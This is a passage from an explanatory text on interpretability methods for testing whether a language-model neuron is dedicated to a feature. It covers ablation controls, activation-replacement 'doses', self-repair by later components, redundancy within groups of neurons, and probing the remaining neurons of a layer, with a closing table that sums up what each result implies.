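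The damage from switching off the neuron should also be compared with the damage from switching off similar neurons, because removing a neuron with a long output vector and large activations will disturb the network whatever the neuron represents. The analyst can measure each neuron's output size by averaging |h| × ‖v‖ over the inputs on which it fires, then choose a few hundred controls from the same layer with similar firing rates and output sizes. Each control should be switched off on inputs that activate it, since most controls won't fire on the target's inputs. A second kind of control uses the target's inputs and adds a random vector of the same length as the target's contribution to the layer's output.

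*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) illustrates why controls should come from the same layer. The study zeroed units it had identified as syntactic and, separately, random units chosen with five different seeds. Removing the syntactic units lowered grammatical accuracy by about 3% at most, but removing random units also did more damage in late layers.

### What to replace the activation with

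"Switching off" a neuron can mean setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. The choice can reverse the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting activations to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on an input and a′ its activation on a matched input that differs only in the feature. If m is the midpoint of a and a′, replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

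λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 swaps in the value from the matched input.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value on the false one. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of 2, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with an average causes milder problems. The doses average close to 0 over the whole dataset, but they can differ greatly between individual pairs.

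If a ReLU neuron outputs zero when the feature is absent, zeroing it gives a dose of exactly −1, the same as swapping in its value from a matched input. Gated neurons are rarely at zero, so swapping is safer for them.

### When later components compensate

Switching a neuron off may do little damage because other parts of the network make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers, which move information between tokens, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary training text, but the repair was noisy and incomplete.

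Backups are hard to identify while the original component is working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a backup above another head only about 60% of the time. Removing the three primary heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance grew, raised this to 94%. The same procedure should work for neurons, with each candidate tested again after the target is removed.

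The word "backup" suggests something that switches on after a failure, but Ahmad and colleagues found that the compensating components were already active. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried much of the answer. They then varied the dose on these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 downstream components supported the right answer. Most responses were close to a straight line:

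E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core neurons carry no signal, and γ is the strength of its connection to them. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component's contribution in the intact model is E = −0.5, which works against the right answer. Removing the core's signal raises the contribution to 0.5, and reversing the signal raises it to 1.5. The component seems to compensate for the core, but γ is the same in all three cases.

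Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses to within about 9% of each component's range. The evidence covers one task and one position in the text, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. We therefore can't infer from these 52 how common such counterweights are elsewhere.

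A counterweight carries the feature partly because it reads the feature from the core neuron, so its compensation is not evidence of an independent second copy. To measure how much damage compensation hides, the analyst can switch off the target neuron while holding every later neuron at its activation from the intact run. If this does much more damage than switching off the target alone, later neurons were compensating for the loss.

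### Groups of neurons that share a job

Removing neurons together can expose redundancy that removing them one at a time misses. Suppose a later layer computes min(1, h₁ + h₂), and both neurons have an activation of 1. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the result from 1 to 0. The analyst can compute

damage from removing both − damage from removing neuron 1 − damage from removing neuron 2

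and a positive result suggests that each neuron can cover for the other. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier experiments in which removing pairs often did more damage than this sum of separate effects.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons that promotes "an" before a vowel. The paper switched off almost all the other hidden neurons in the six layers that contain the group, then tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts. It measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same. The divergence was between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever single neuron was removed, so no single neuron in the group was essential, including the one that was strongest by itself.

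The six neurons are in six different layers, so each could be the only neuron in its layer with this role and still be dispensable. Correlations within a layer would not show this. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In a group that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking critical neurons one at a time had little effect, but masking enough of them together made performance collapse abruptly. When many neurons carry a feature, removing its direction from the layer's output may be more informative than removing neurons, because it removes the feature from all of them at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling one unit that separates function words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, and attributes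 this to the many other units that carry the distinction.

### One neuron's share of a computation

Most computations that researchers have traced involve many neurons. In the earlier experiment on singular and plural verbs, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They then fixed all but the highest-ranked neurons at their averages. On new sentences, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, which is about as many units as a circuit of sparse autoencoder features needed. An older method of estimating each neuron's effect had made neurons look somewhat less efficient than autoencoder features.

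These 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the model's hidden neurons, so the circuit is very sparse. But if they contributed equally, each would account for only 0.5% of the preference. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They fixed the 200 at their averages, left the other neurons alone, and found that almost none of the preference remained. The other neurons therefore could not effectively replace the group, though some individual neurons in it may have been replaceable.

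These circuits are small partly because they only have to preserve one contrast. By inneratom-ai's counts, reproducing all of a model's predictions takes far more neurons. However, Tigges and colleagues found that most activations on any one token are weak enough to remove with little loss.

Neurons' contributions can also be very uneven. Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a substantial estimated effect and sorted 23 of them into six groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

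One neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions asking for a capital. That neuron is in layer 23, which contains another neuron from the same group. A neuron can therefore change the top answer even when another neuron in its layer has the same role.

The true-or-false task gives another example of a large individual share. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core neurons' activations for those from the opposite statement, the models' preference for the right answer fell by between 53% and 57%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this took only one neuron, which promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Swapping neurons that carried the entire signal would completely reverse the preference, a fall of 200%, so the core neurons carry a little over a quarter of the signal.

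Facts seem to be spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they could be interpreted even though few were essential. So if the model still gets a fact right with a neuron switched off, that is weak evidence against a description of the neuron.

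### Recovering the feature from the remaining neurons

The last step tests directly whether the rest of the layer contains the feature. The analyst labels inputs by whether the feature is present, deletes the target neuron from the table of activations, and trains a classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the other neurons. The labels must come from the inputs because predicting the target's activation, as in the section on measurement, would miss any part of the feature that the target doesn't respond to.

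Accuracy is a misleading score for rare features. If a feature is present on 0.1% of inputs, a probe that always outputs "absent" is 99.9% accurate. AUC, precision and recall avoid this problem. A probe might also rely on a related feature, such as a neuron for Portugal when the probe is meant to detect Lisbon, so the test set should include texts that mention only one of the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes more generally that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

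A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the other neurons, as the next weight matrix does. If it succeeds, later layers could get the feature directly from those neurons, without the target. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the network would first have to compute the feature. In the earlier example, a neuron is on when exactly one of two others is. A linear probe on those two neurons can get at most 75% of cases right, while a nonlinear probe can get all of them right.

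Suppose the target neuron has zero correlation with every other neuron. If it were an exact copy of the feature, the feature would also have zero correlation with the other neurons, and a linear-regression probe on them would recover nothing. So if the probe does recover the feature, the target is not an exact copy of it. The description may be too broad, as when an analyst labels the Lisbon neuron "place names" and the probe finds the neurons for other places.

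A flexible nonlinear probe could rebuild the feature from the other neurons even if none of them had computed it, because the other neurons in a wide layer may preserve nearly all the information in the layer's input. Training the same probe on that input gives a baseline. If the probe does equally well there, its success on the other neurons shows only that the information was already available in the input.

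Either probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information in the other neurons. To test whether it does, the analyst can switch off the target neuron, then remove the linear probe's direction from the other neurons' activations. If this makes predictions that depend on the feature noticeably worse than removing a random direction of similar size does, the network was relying on the other neurons as well.

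Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that, for a category as broad as harmful text, the selected neurons miss information that a model has elsewhere. A single neuron might better match a narrower feature, such as one city.

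### What each result implies for "dedicated"

The ablation and probe results are evidence about whether other neurons in the layer carry the feature. Finding out whether the target neuron also carries a second feature requires checking what happens when it fires and the first feature is absent.

| Result | No other neuron in the layer carries the feature | The neuron carries no other feature |
|---|---|---|
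| Switching it off harms predictions that need the feature, and probes on the rest fail | Supported | No evidence |
| Switching it off harms those predictions, but a linear probe on the rest succeeds | Doubtful: others contain the feature but do not fully replace the neuron | No evidence |
| Switching it off does little, and a linear probe on the rest succeeds | Probably false, if the network uses the others' information | No evidence |
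| Switching it off does little, and probes on the rest fail | Possible, but the network may not use the feature, or later layers may compensate | No evidence |
| Switching it off changes predictions when it fires without the feature | No evidence | Probably false, unless a better description covers both cases |
| Switching it off changes nothing when it fires without the feature | No evidence | Supported for the inputs tested, unless later layers compensate |

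In the second row, the target neuron may matter because its contribution is larger than the others', or because later layers need the combined signal to cross a threshold. Increasing the other neurons' activations while the target is off can help distinguish these explanations from a real difference in function. If this restores the predictions, the others carry usable information about the feature and were only too weak to replace the target. If it does not, they may contain the feature in a form that later layers cannot use.
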